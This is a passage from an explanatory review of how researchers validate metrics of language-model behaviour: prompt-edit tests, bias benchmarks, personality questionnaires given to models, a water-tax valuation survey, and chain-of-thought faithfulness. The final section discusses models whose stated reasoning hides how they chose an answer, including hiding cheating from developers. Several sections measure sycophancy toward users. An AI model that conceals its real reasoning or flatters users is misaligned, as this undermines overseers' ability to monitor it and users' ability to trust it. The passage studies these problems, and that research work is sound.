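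| Compress | Puts the same content in far fewer words | Density | Passed |
| Specify | Makes every vague requirement checkable | Verifiable specificity | Passed |
| Exemplify | Ties the request to two known examples | Use of examples | Passed |
| Name | Names three branded candidates | Named alternatives | Passed |
| Disclose | Adds two sentences of personal background | Self-disclosure | Passed |
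| Soften | Hedges everything, so the user sounds undecided | Soft or unsettled constraints | Moved the wrong way |
| Densify | Adds extra short requirements | Density | Declared invalid |

They wrote down the predictions before any edited prompt existed. A separate language model then wrote the edits from plain descriptions of the constructs. It was given neither the loadings nor the word "factor". If it had been told that density depends on spans per token, it could have tailored its edits to the formula instead of to the ordinary idea of a dense request. They scored the edited prompts with the factor model they had already fitted. Refitting it on the new prompts could have shifted the factors towards the edits.

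Each edit had to move the target factor in the predicted direction, move it at least as far as any other factor, and keep the movement of the other factors within a bound set beforehand. Most expected-direction checks include only the first requirement. The other two apply Campbell and Fiske's point that a test can fail by responding to the wrong thing.

The bound is needed even when the target score moves the most. Suppose padding lowers density by 2 points and self-disclosure by 1.5. Density has moved in the right direction and by the larger amount, but only the bound would detect that the two scores clearly overlap.

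These criteria make lucky passes much rarer. If a factor's name had nothing to do with its score and all six factors were equally likely to move furthest, the target would move furthest and in the right direction about once in 12 tries, compared with once in two for direction alone. The real odds of a lucky pass were higher because Baek and colleagues had taken the names from the loadings. Padding a prompt with filler adds tokens but no requests, so density has to fall unless the tagger mistakes the filler for requests, which means the padding test mostly tests the tagger.

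### Results and the noise floor

Twenty of the 24 criteria held. Six of the eight edits passed, with values of Cohen's d (the average shift divided by a standard deviation) between 1.0 and 4.6. These effects are very large, but the edits were also drastic. Real users seldom hedge everything or make every requirement checkable, so the values reflect the strength of the edits as much as the quality of the metric.

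Baek and colleagues also tagged the same 180 prompts a second time to measure how much the scores move without any edits. They ran the tagger at temperature 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, but the factor scores still moved by 0.029 to 0.135 on average, depending on the factor, on a scale where the standard deviation across messages is about 1. The six successful edits moved their target factors 9 to 49 times as far as retagging did.

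Comparing the shifts with variation from repeat scoring is a more lenient test than comparing them with variation from paraphrasing. Shifts of one or two standard deviations would probably exceed the paraphrase variation too, but a neutral rewording of the same prompts would have tested this with little extra work.

### Two edits that failed

"Densify" added about two spans and ten tokens to the average prompt. The density score depends on a ratio, and the edit raised both the numerator and the denominator. A prompt with 5 requests in 25 tokens has a density of 0.20. Adding two requests and ten tokens makes it 7 in 35, which is still 0.20. Baek and colleagues said that this was their own error and that the test was invalid, so they drew no conclusion about the metric from it.

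This is mostly right, though perhaps a little generous. In a wordier prompt, with 5 requests in 50 tokens, the same edit raises the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.12, so the prediction was weak but not always empty. The failure also shows that the score barely reflects what many people would mean by "density", which is how many requirements are packed into a prompt.

They then wrote "pad" and "compress" as replacements and registered new predictions for them, and both passed. One edit should lower density and the other should raise it, so a tagger that gave every edited prompt a lower density would have failed one of them.

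Baek and colleagues had named one factor for soft or unsettled constraints, and they predicted that the "Soften" edit, which hedged everything, would raise it, but it fell by 0.79. The edit itself seemed to have worked, since the tagger rated the users' preferences as 1.53 points less settled on the 1-to-5 scale and their requirements as half a point less specific. Baek and colleagues concluded that the factor's name was wrong.

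The strongest evidence for this came from comparing two edits. "Specify" makes requirements firmer and "soften" makes them looser, but both lowered the factor. A scale that runs from firm to soft cannot fall in both cases. If they had tested only "specify", the result would have seemed to confirm the factor's incorrect name, because a measure of soft constraints should fall when the constraints become checkable.

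Both edits make a prompt uniform, either precise throughout or vague throughout. Baek and colleagues therefore suggest that the factor measures how far a user mixes precise and vague requirements, as when someone asks for a thing "under $800" that is also "something nice". The factor correlates more strongly with variation in specificity within a prompt than with any other feature, but the correlation of 0.489 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. They also arrived at this interpretation by looking at the results that had refuted the earlier one.

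They say that nobody has tested whether the new name fits. The obvious test is to make half of a vague prompt's requirements precise and leave the rest unchanged, which should raise the score. Making the other half precise should then lower it. Few rival explanations predict a rise followed by a fall, so this would be a much riskier prediction than the original one.

### Separating two constructs that depend on length

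The "Disclose" edit narrowly passed. Its two sentences of personal background raised the self-disclosure score by 0.84. They also lowered density by 0.78, because they added words without adding requests. Baek and colleagues had predicted this side effect. The 0.06 difference in size between the two shifts was smaller than the relevant noise, 0.07, and the order of the two factors changed when the researchers tagged the prompts again. The edit therefore could not show that self-disclosure and density are separate constructs.

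The "pad" edit could test whether density changes independently of self-disclosure, because it adds words that contain neither a request nor a fact about the user. It lowered density by 2.12 and self-disclosure by only 0.11, a ratio of about 19 to 1, so density can change a great deal while self-disclosure barely changes.

However, the evidence covers only one direction, because none of the eight edits raises self-disclosure without changing density. Replacing a neutral sentence with a personal one of the same length might do this. Separating sycophancy from warmth also requires edits that change each one without the other.

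### Who decides that the edit was at fault

Baek and colleagues attributed one failure to the edit and the other to the metric's name. Both explanations are reasonable, but they chose them after seeing the results. A researcher who can always blame the edit will never have to give up a metric. If "densify" had passed, probably nobody would have looked closely enough to notice the problem with the ratio, and the result would have counted as a success.

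A manipulation check can limit this freedom if it uses evidence from outside the metric. For "soften", a researcher could ask human readers which user in each pair sounds less decided. If the readers can't tell, the test is void, whichever way the score moved. If they can tell and the score moves opposite to the prediction, the failure counts against the metric or its name.

The checks on "soften" do not quite meet this standard, because the ratings of settledness and specificity came from the same tagger that supplies the factor scores. They show that the edit changed the tagger's ratings, but if the tagger rated hedged language incorrectly, the checks would contain the same error.

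"Densify" shows that even a good manipulation check isn't always enough. The edit added short requirements, as intended. The mistake was in deriving the predicted score from the edit, and human readers would not have found it. Someone could have found it beforehand by working through the formula for a few invented prompts.

Registration prevents a researcher from changing a prediction after the scores are known. It works best when the plan also fixes the manipulation check, the result that would void a test and the number of attempts allowed. Without a limit on attempts, someone can keep writing new edits until enough pass. Baek and colleagues disclosed that "pad" and "compress" were a second round, and they kept the criteria for "densify" in the total of 24. If we count only the first round and assume that every successful edit met all three criteria, four of six edits passed and 14 of 18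 criteria held, a somewhat weaker result.

An older case shows what can happen when nobody checks the pairs properly. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) introduced a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyping than the other. A language model counts as biased if it usually assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence. The developers had crowdworkers validate samples from their benchmark and from StereoSet, a similar one. The validation rate was 80% for CrowS-Pairs and 62% for StereoSet, and the developers argued that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable.

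But *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) points out that the crowdworkers who validated both benchmarks confirmed only that a stereotype was present. That doesn't establish that the two sentences in a pair differ only in the stereotype. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues found 22 kinds of defect in the two benchmarks' pairs, from unclear ideas of what a stereotype is to poor control over what changed between the sentences. The *CrowS-Pairs* developers now warn on their data page that the benchmark "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models.

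Some of the defects are easy to see. One StereoSet item meant to test gender contrasts a young grandfather with an old one, so it mainly tests age. A CrowS-Pairs item swaps "women" for "house burglars" in a sentence about murder. If a model scores the version with burglars higher, that is very little evidence about bias concerning women.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar repaired the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They removed the items they could not fix and rewrote others so that only the gender changed, which left 410 of 462. The rank correlation between models' bias scores on the two benchmarks, a sign of convergent validity, rose from 0.325 to 0.447 after the repair. StereoSet had concentrated on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour, so they also balanced the kinds of stereotype, and the correlation reached 0.667.

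Judging by the p-values, they compared only about 20 models, so the first increase could easily be due to chance. The larger improvement came after balancing, which suggests that clean pairs are not enough if two tests cover different parts of the construct. Even a correlation of 0.667 shows that two similar tests agree, but not that either predicts discrimination in use.

Later researchers responded to the criticism in different ways. *StereoDetect* (2025) describes many pitfalls in StereoSet and reworks part of it into a new dataset. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses CrowS-Pairs to detect bias, but cautions that it captures bias only partially. A flawed set of contrast pairs can evidently stay in use for years after its own developers have warned about it.

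### What the edits leave untested

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that no human has validated the tagger's features. If the tagger missed requests that users bury in long stories, no test so far would reveal the error. It would miss them in every chat log, so the same factors would keep appearing, and adding filler to a prompt would still lower its density.

Such an error would matter a lot, because their main finding concerns long messages with few requests. When they grouped messages by factor scores, this group made up 16% of the largest log they used for fitting. Across all the logs, chatbots directly answered 19% of the messages in this group, compared with 67% in an ordinary baseline group, and asked for clarification hardly more often than in the baseline. If the tagger misses buried requests, some of these messages may have contained plenty of information after all.

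The tested names also come from a different factor analysis than the one behind this finding. Before the edited-prompt test, Baek and colleagues tagged the messages again with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated the analysis. They found six factors again, but not the same six. For example, the new analysis merged density with a factor for message length, while the original analysis had used both to pick out the long, thin messages. Their claim that five of their six names survived therefore applies strictly to the names from the second analysis.

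There is some evidence that the scores predict things outside the prompt. After controlling for topic, chatbot, source and message length, adding a message's group improved the prediction of whether it got a direct answer by about 0.01 in pseudo-R², where 1 would be perfect prediction. It improved the prediction of reply length by 0.002 in ordinary R².

A language model from the same family coded those replies, so two people checked a sample of 100. The model found direct answers in 40% of the replies to baseline messages and 20% of the replies to long, thin ones. One annotator's figures were 100% and 43%, a larger drop, but the other's were 92% and 93%, which is no drop. Baek and colleagues attribute the second annotator's result to a loose reading of the instructions, and that annotator did agree more with the model under a stricter rule. Both annotators found that replies to the long,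 thin messages less often discussed features that a buyer could check in advance. But the original labels don't support Baek and colleagues' claim that both annotators reproduced the difference in direct answers.

For a better test, a researcher could send each original prompt and its padded version to the same chatbot, then ask people to rate how useful the replies were without telling them which prompt each reply answered. If padding lowered the density score by two points and the replies were just as useful, "density" would still be an accurate name for the score, but researchers could not use it to identify which users get worse advice.

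## Personality questionnaires and a valuation survey given to models

Personality questionnaires provide more of this outside evidence, because several research groups have given models both a questionnaire and a set of tasks and compared the results. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I am the life of the party". The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

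### Giving a personality inventory to a model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two Big Five inventories, with 300 and 44 statements, to 18 language models. Each statement had its own prompt, which began with a short biography of an imaginary person, including details such as "I like to remodel homes", and ended with the answer options. They recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. Fifty biographies, five wordings of the instructions and five of the options gave them 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They needed this variety because two tests can correlate only if the scores on each differ between respondents.

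Their argument for validity followed Campbell and Fiske. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, scales for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. These correlations were about 0.5 higher than those between scales for different traits, which exceeded the 0.40 gap the researchers had required. In models without instruction training, the average correlation between scales for the same trait was close to zero. The team also gave the models 11 related questionnaires. In the larger instruction-trained models, for example, more agreeable respondents scored lower on aggression, as more agreeable people do. The team called this criterion validity, although the aggression scores also came from a questionnaire rather than from observed behaviour.

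The researchers then tried to change the scores with prompts that described the respondent using adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative". Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" set one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels.

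This is a harder test than comparing two extremes. But a model can pass it by reading comprehension alone if a prompt tells it to be extremely talkative and it then answers questionnaire items about how sociable it is.

Questionnaires might agree only because they share a method, so Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the same prompts that had shaped the questionnaire answers. A separate text-analysis tool then rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in research on people. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García described the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation "can predict behaviour in the real world".

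However, the prompt determined both the questionnaire score and the rating of the posts. If the requested trait level correlates at 0.9 with the score and at 0.75 with the rating, the score and the rating will correlate at about 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68, even if only the prompt connects them. The reported correlation of 0.67 is only roughly comparable, because it also covers prompts aimed at other traits. Still, models that follow instructions well would be expected to produce a correlation of about that size, whether or not the questionnaire can predict anything without the instructions.

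### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that had much less in common with the questionnaires. The researchers gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire. To measure risk-taking, they had each model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. To measure stereotyping, they had it match the names of social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". For honesty, they had it answer factual questions and state its confidence twice, then checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed consistent. For sycophancy, they measured whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

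Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of many of the associations between traits and tasks. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to conform more. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, with associations in the predicted direction 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

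The researchers next told the models to adopt an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one, and tested whether they could tell from the scores which prompts contained the persona. They used logistic regression, in which the coefficient β is the change in the log-odds that a prompt contained the persona when a score rises by one standard deviation.

| Persona | Score used to detect it | β across three persona wordings |
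|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy in the dilemmas | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking in the card game | −0.14 to 0.20 |

A β of 3.6 multiplies the odds by about 37, and a β of 0.32 by about 1.4. The coefficients measure how well a score reveals the persona, not how far the persona moved the score. The sycophancy result was also significant for at least one wording, so the persona may have had a small effect on behaviour. But anyone who validated the agreeableness score with personas alone would have seen it pass by a wide margin and expected a far more compliant model than the dilemmas showed.

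Han and colleagues' test was hard to pass, because self-reports predict behaviour poorly in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), which proposes measuring models by their behaviour instead, cites work by Dang, King and Inzlicht that puts the correlation between people's self-reports and their behaviour at roughly 0 to 0.20 for traits such as self-control and risk preference. Much of Han and colleagues' analysis also looked at one model at a time, so the scores varied only with the system prompt, the sampling temperature and chance. If a model always describes itself as cautious and always plays cautiously, its scores have almost no variation to correlate, and the analysis will fail to show that its self-report is accurate.

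### Better questions and newer models

In a follow-up on the first of these problems, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), the same group asked 11 models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers asked the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

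| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07 even within one conversation, so the specific questions were an improvement on them.

The sycophancy result changes what the improvement means, because answering the questions evidently affected how the models then behaved. Models reported similar intentions in both settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but their actual sycophancy in one setting was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). The right-hand column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how a chatbot will treat users who never give it a questionnaire. In that column, only 2 of the 11 models kept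 a clearly positive correlation across tasks. Personas generally made the self-reports more stable between conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlation for stereotyping as agreeing with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the prediction easier to satisfy. A developer who took the self-reports at face value would also be misled, because models that expressed a stronger intention to be fair produced more stereotyped associations.

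Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing models. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found five factors with Cronbach's alphas of at least 0.93. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five factors.

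This study compares models with one another, so a lack of variation within a single model is no longer a problem. Even so, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were noisy but consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For example, Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

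Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with 25 models its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but at only 0.18 with the ratings of people. If he had used only the judge models, he could have reported decent convergent validity. The evidence that the two correlations differ comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04, so the result needs repeating.

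### Self-description as the construct

A defender of the questionnaires can accept all of this and argue that the score would still measure how a model describes itself, which matters in its own right when users ask a chatbot what it is like. Contreras presents his questionnaire as a measure of self-description. Shao, Tao and colleagues take a similar view in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026). They gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English and treated the results as response signatures, without attributing human traits to the models. The profiles were consistent enough over five repetitions to identify which model had produced them.

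The narrower claim still needs evidence, and repeatability isn't enough. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out that a respondent who prefers one end of the scale regardless of the question will also be very consistent. They describe an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the preference for one end. The value of k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, someone with an anxiety of 4 and no bias answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second. Someone with an average anxiety of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both.

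If respondents differ mainly in a trait, their average answers to statements describing a high level of it should correlate negatively with their average answers to statements describing a low level. In almost 21,000 people, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.82 to −0.69. In 56 models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

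This result is compatible with the 0.90 correlations from 2023, because Serapio-García and colleagues compared biographies within a model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models without any biography. Comparing models is the relevant test if the score is meant to describe a particular model. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed a weaker version of the pattern, so the problem may be smaller in the best current systems.

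Other results also count against reading the scores simply as self-description. When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13% of items, ranging from 2% for one Gemini model to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They reasonably treat these gaps as part of a model's signature, but the averages over the remaining items then cover different questions for different models.

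A better test of the narrower claim would be to ask each model to describe itself in its own words, have people rate the descriptions, and compare the ratings with the questionnaire scores. The model's behaviour would still have to be observed directly.

### Models as advisers on a water-quality tax

Economists have long had to judge survey answers that can't be checked against a correct answer. A clean river has no market price, so they ask people whether they would vote for a clean-up at a given cost and check whether the votes change as economic theory predicts. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this method to six language models. They used a survey that Vossler and colleagues had given to households in three large American river basins. They asked each model to advise a family of four whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would charge the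 family a fixed tax every year for five years.

The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. The policy improves all the water in an area by one level, raises all water worse than Level 3 to Level 3, or raises all water worse than Level 2 to Level 2. The area is the family's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, or a region about 25 times larger that contains the family's watershed. Alexander and Kling combined these nine policies with ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and with incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They repeated each question ten times, which gave 16,200 votes in all.

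They made three kinds of prediction:

- **Price:** the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.
- **Scope:** a larger good should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Bringing all water up to Level 2 does everything that Level 3 would do and more, and cleaning the region also cleans the family's own watershed. They also expected a distant watershed to be worth less than the family's own.
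- **Income:** a richer family should be willing to pay more.

A person who breaks one of these rules may only have found the survey confusing. Alexander and Kling argue that an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, so they asked for the model's advice instead of its own preferences. They registered their predictions about income and the large region before collecting the votes that tested them. The other tests at $75,000 were part of an exploratory first round.

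In the survey, a model's willingness to pay is the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes are yes. For example, if a model votes yes 8 times out of 10 at $500, 6 times at $750 and 3 times at $1,000, its willingness to pay is $1,000. If at least half the votes are still yes at $3,000, the method can only establish that its willingness to pay is above $3,000.

As a second measure, they fitted a smooth curve to the votes:

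P(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

Support is one half when α − βt = 0, so willingness to pay is α/β. With α = 3 and β = 0.002 per dollar, that is $1,500. If β is close to zero, the model hardly responds to the tax and the ratio is not meaningful.

### Who passed

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, even when a family earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the watershed was distant, but recommended cleaning the family's own watershed at almost any price. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave clear demand curves. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time.

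These two models also passed every scope and income test that Alexander and Kling could score. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. The other tests were easier. A distant watershed was worth less than the family's own in all 33 scored comparisons, and willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 scored comparisons.

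The $3,000 ceiling made some of these passes easy. Alexander and Kling did not score a comparison when both amounts were above the ceiling. When only the amount that was supposed to be larger was above it, the model passed, but the size of the difference was unknown. Ten votes per price is also a small sample. A model that votes yes 60% of the time at some price will still give fewer than five yes votes in ten about 17% of the time, and its estimated willingness to pay will then be too low.

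### Right order, doubtful size

Passing every test did not bring the two models close to the people who had answered the original survey. These are the estimates from the fitted curve for improving the water by one level, in dollars per year at an income of $75,000:

| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
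| Human mean | 316 | 165 | 300 |

Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The scope tests could not have revealed this because they only compare a model's answers with one another, and multiplying every answer by five would not change their order. The human mean for the whole region was slightly lower than the mean for the family's own watershed. This makes the people's answers look a little less coherent than the models', though the difference is within sampling error. The people's answers may still be closer to what clean water is worth to them.

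Sonnet 5's curve implies advising the family to vote yes on cleaning its own watershed at $1,000 a year, or $5,000 over five years. If the family values the improvement at the human mean, it is worth about $1,600 to them. This comparison is approximate because the human figures are survey estimates averaged over households with watersheds of different sizes. But Alexander and Kling have no independent evidence that would justify the models' higher figures.

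The income results show the same problem. The models' willingness to pay rose with income, as predicted, but with an elasticity between 1.0, which means it rose in proportion to income, and 2.2. If the elasticity is constant, raising income from $35,000 to $75,000 roughly doubles willingness to pay at 1.0 and multiplies it by more than five at 2.2. Studies of people usually find elasticities well below 1. This illustrates Meehl's complaint about directional predictions, because the models passed a test for a positive elasticity but could have failed a stricter test for an elasticity below 1.

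The older models' answers also depended on how Alexander and Kling asked the question. In an earlier round, they had asked four of the models for the highest tax a family with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. Yet when asked how a poorer family should vote on a $3,000 tax, Haiku recommended yes every time. GPT-4o mini was similarly inconsistent. Answers to the open question also changed when the models could reason before naming a figure, increasing by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o.

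One possible explanation is the kind of response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested the reverse order, though they plan to. If a model tends to choose the last option or the word "yes", its votes could stay the same at every price even though it can name a sensible maximum. Sonnet 5 and Terra were not among the four models in the open-ended round, so nobody knows whether their answers would agree across formats.

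Alexander and Kling also acknowledge that a model could pass with a rule of thumb. For example, a model would pass every test if it ignored all information about the water and recommended paying up to 2% of income for any policy that includes the family's own watershed and 1% for any other. For a family earning $75,000, the limits would be $1,500 and $750. The model's votes would respond to price, and its support would rise with income and fall with distance. The scope test requires only that the larger improvement be worth at least as much as the smaller one, and this rule values them equally.

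A test could detect such a rule by changing something the rule ignores. For example, a policy that doesn't change the water should be worth nothing, but a model following the rule would still recommend paying $1,500 a year for it. Models may also have learned from the economic literature which answers are expected in these surveys. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of the water-quality scale to reduce this risk, but a model that knows the general principles could give those answers without recognising the survey.

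The personality questionnaires and the valuation survey have different weaknesses. Personality scores move almost perfectly with a persona but mostly do not predict the model's later behaviour. They also have no natural unit, so an agreeableness score of 4.2 cannot be called four times too high. Willingness to pay is measured in dollars, so implausible amounts are easy to notice, but the models never pay the tax, so there is no behaviour to compare with their advice. A researcher could make that comparison possible by giving a model control of a family's budget and offering it the same policies. If the model then spent $1,155 a year on a one-level improvement in water quality, its advice would have predicted its behaviour, but the family might still be paying several times what the improvement was worth to them.

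## Chain-of-thought faithfulness: a metric that tracked accuracy

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. The reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Developers who read the reasoning to check whether a model is cheating on a task need it to be faithful, because unfaithful reasoning could leave the cheating out.

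A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model chose its answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. Suppose a user writes "I think it's C", and the model picks C for that reason but gives an argument for C that never mentions the user's remark. The argument may be sound, but it isn't how the model chose. Reading the argument wouldn't reveal this, so researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes too.

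### Answers with and without reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) proposed several tests of this kind. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model continued from there and calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the written reasoning. If it had still chosen 7.2%, the reasoning might have been post hoc, meaning that the model produced it after settling on an answer.

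To compare models of different sizes, they used a cheaper test. The model answers each question once without reasoning and once with it, and the metric is how often the two answers match. More matches count as less faithful. Here is the test on five invented questions with four options each:

| Question | Right answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is the largest? | C | C | C |
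| Which gas do plants use to make sugar? | B | B | B |
| What does a €40 coat cost after a cut of 25% and another of 10%? | D | A | D |
| Some cooks are poets and all poets are tall. Are some cooks tall? | A | A | C |
| How many days after 3 March is 1 April? | B | D | D |

The answers match on three questions out of five, so the model is 60% unfaithful by this metric. The reasoning about the cooks counts as faithful, although it led the model to a wrong answer. The reasoning about the planet, "Jupiter is the largest, so C", counts as unfaithful even if the model did reach its answer that way.

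Lanham and colleagues ran this test on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with chatbots of 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They expected larger models to look less faithful, because a model that can answer directly needs its reasoning less. On seven benchmarks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On six of those, it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than that of any other size. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the researchers suspected that these models could not yet use it. On addition problems, models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often as they got larger and the problems got easier. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

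These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of interest as an example of how to interpret a metric. Lanham and colleagues defended the low-compute test by noting its close agreement with two others, one that cut the reasoning short and one that added a mistake to it. But all three tests count changed answers, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no independent way to see how the models actually reasoned.

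Their own results for the 175-billion-parameter model gave reason to doubt the metric. The score from cutting the reasoning short, where higher means more faithful, ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems. The model's accuracy without reasoning was 96% on the science questions and 28% on the algebra. Across all eight benchmarks, the correlation between the score and accuracy was about −0.94. They noticed that the model seemed to rely on its reasoning most where it did badly without it, but they took this as a likely cause of faithfulness, not a problem with the metric.

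### The replication and the favourite letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on the same eight benchmarks, with the same metric, for three families of openly available models: Llama 2, Pythia DPO and Google's FLAN models. They partly reproduced the original pattern. In the Pythia family, matches fell with size and then rose again, but the turning point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In the Llama 2 family, matches rose with size from the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

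Results from the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, explain part of the pattern. On one set of easy science questions, its answers with and without reasoning matched 100% of the time, which the metric would count as completely unfaithful reasoning. Its accuracy was 23%, about chance, and its answers matched because it favoured one letter. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose published version always lists the right answer as A, it scored 100% without reasoning, but 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options.

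They corrected for this by measuring how strongly each model sticks to a letter. They asked every question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and calculated

N = share of questions on which the model chose the same letter both times

normalised unfaithfulness = share of matches with and without reasoning / N

A model that always picks A has 100% matches and an N of 100%, so its normalised score is 1. A capable model still picks the right answer after the options are reordered, and that answer keeps its old letter only about one time in four. If the model has 75% matches and an N of 30%, its score is 2.5. After this correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the V-shaped curve for the Pythia family became much flatter.

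The correction also revealed that more accurate models had higher unfaithfulness scores. Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variance in the scores before the correction (R² = 0.025) and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the metric was too crude to measure faithfulness.

Part of that 74% comes from the correction itself. N falls as a model gets better at following the right answer, so dividing by N raises the scores of capable models whatever their reasoning is like. But Bentham and colleagues also tried a method that needs no division. They put the options in a different order for the two runs and counted how often the model chose the same content, not the same letter. The relationship with accuracy was then even stronger, with an R² of 0.862. Their results on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of harder school science questions, show the effect clearly:

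| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Matches, same order | Matches, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 24% | 99.6% | 23% |
| Pythia 1B | 28% | 36% | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 26% | 34% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 67% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67% | 71% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 76% | 75% |

Anyone who had only the last column could make a good guess at the accuracy column.

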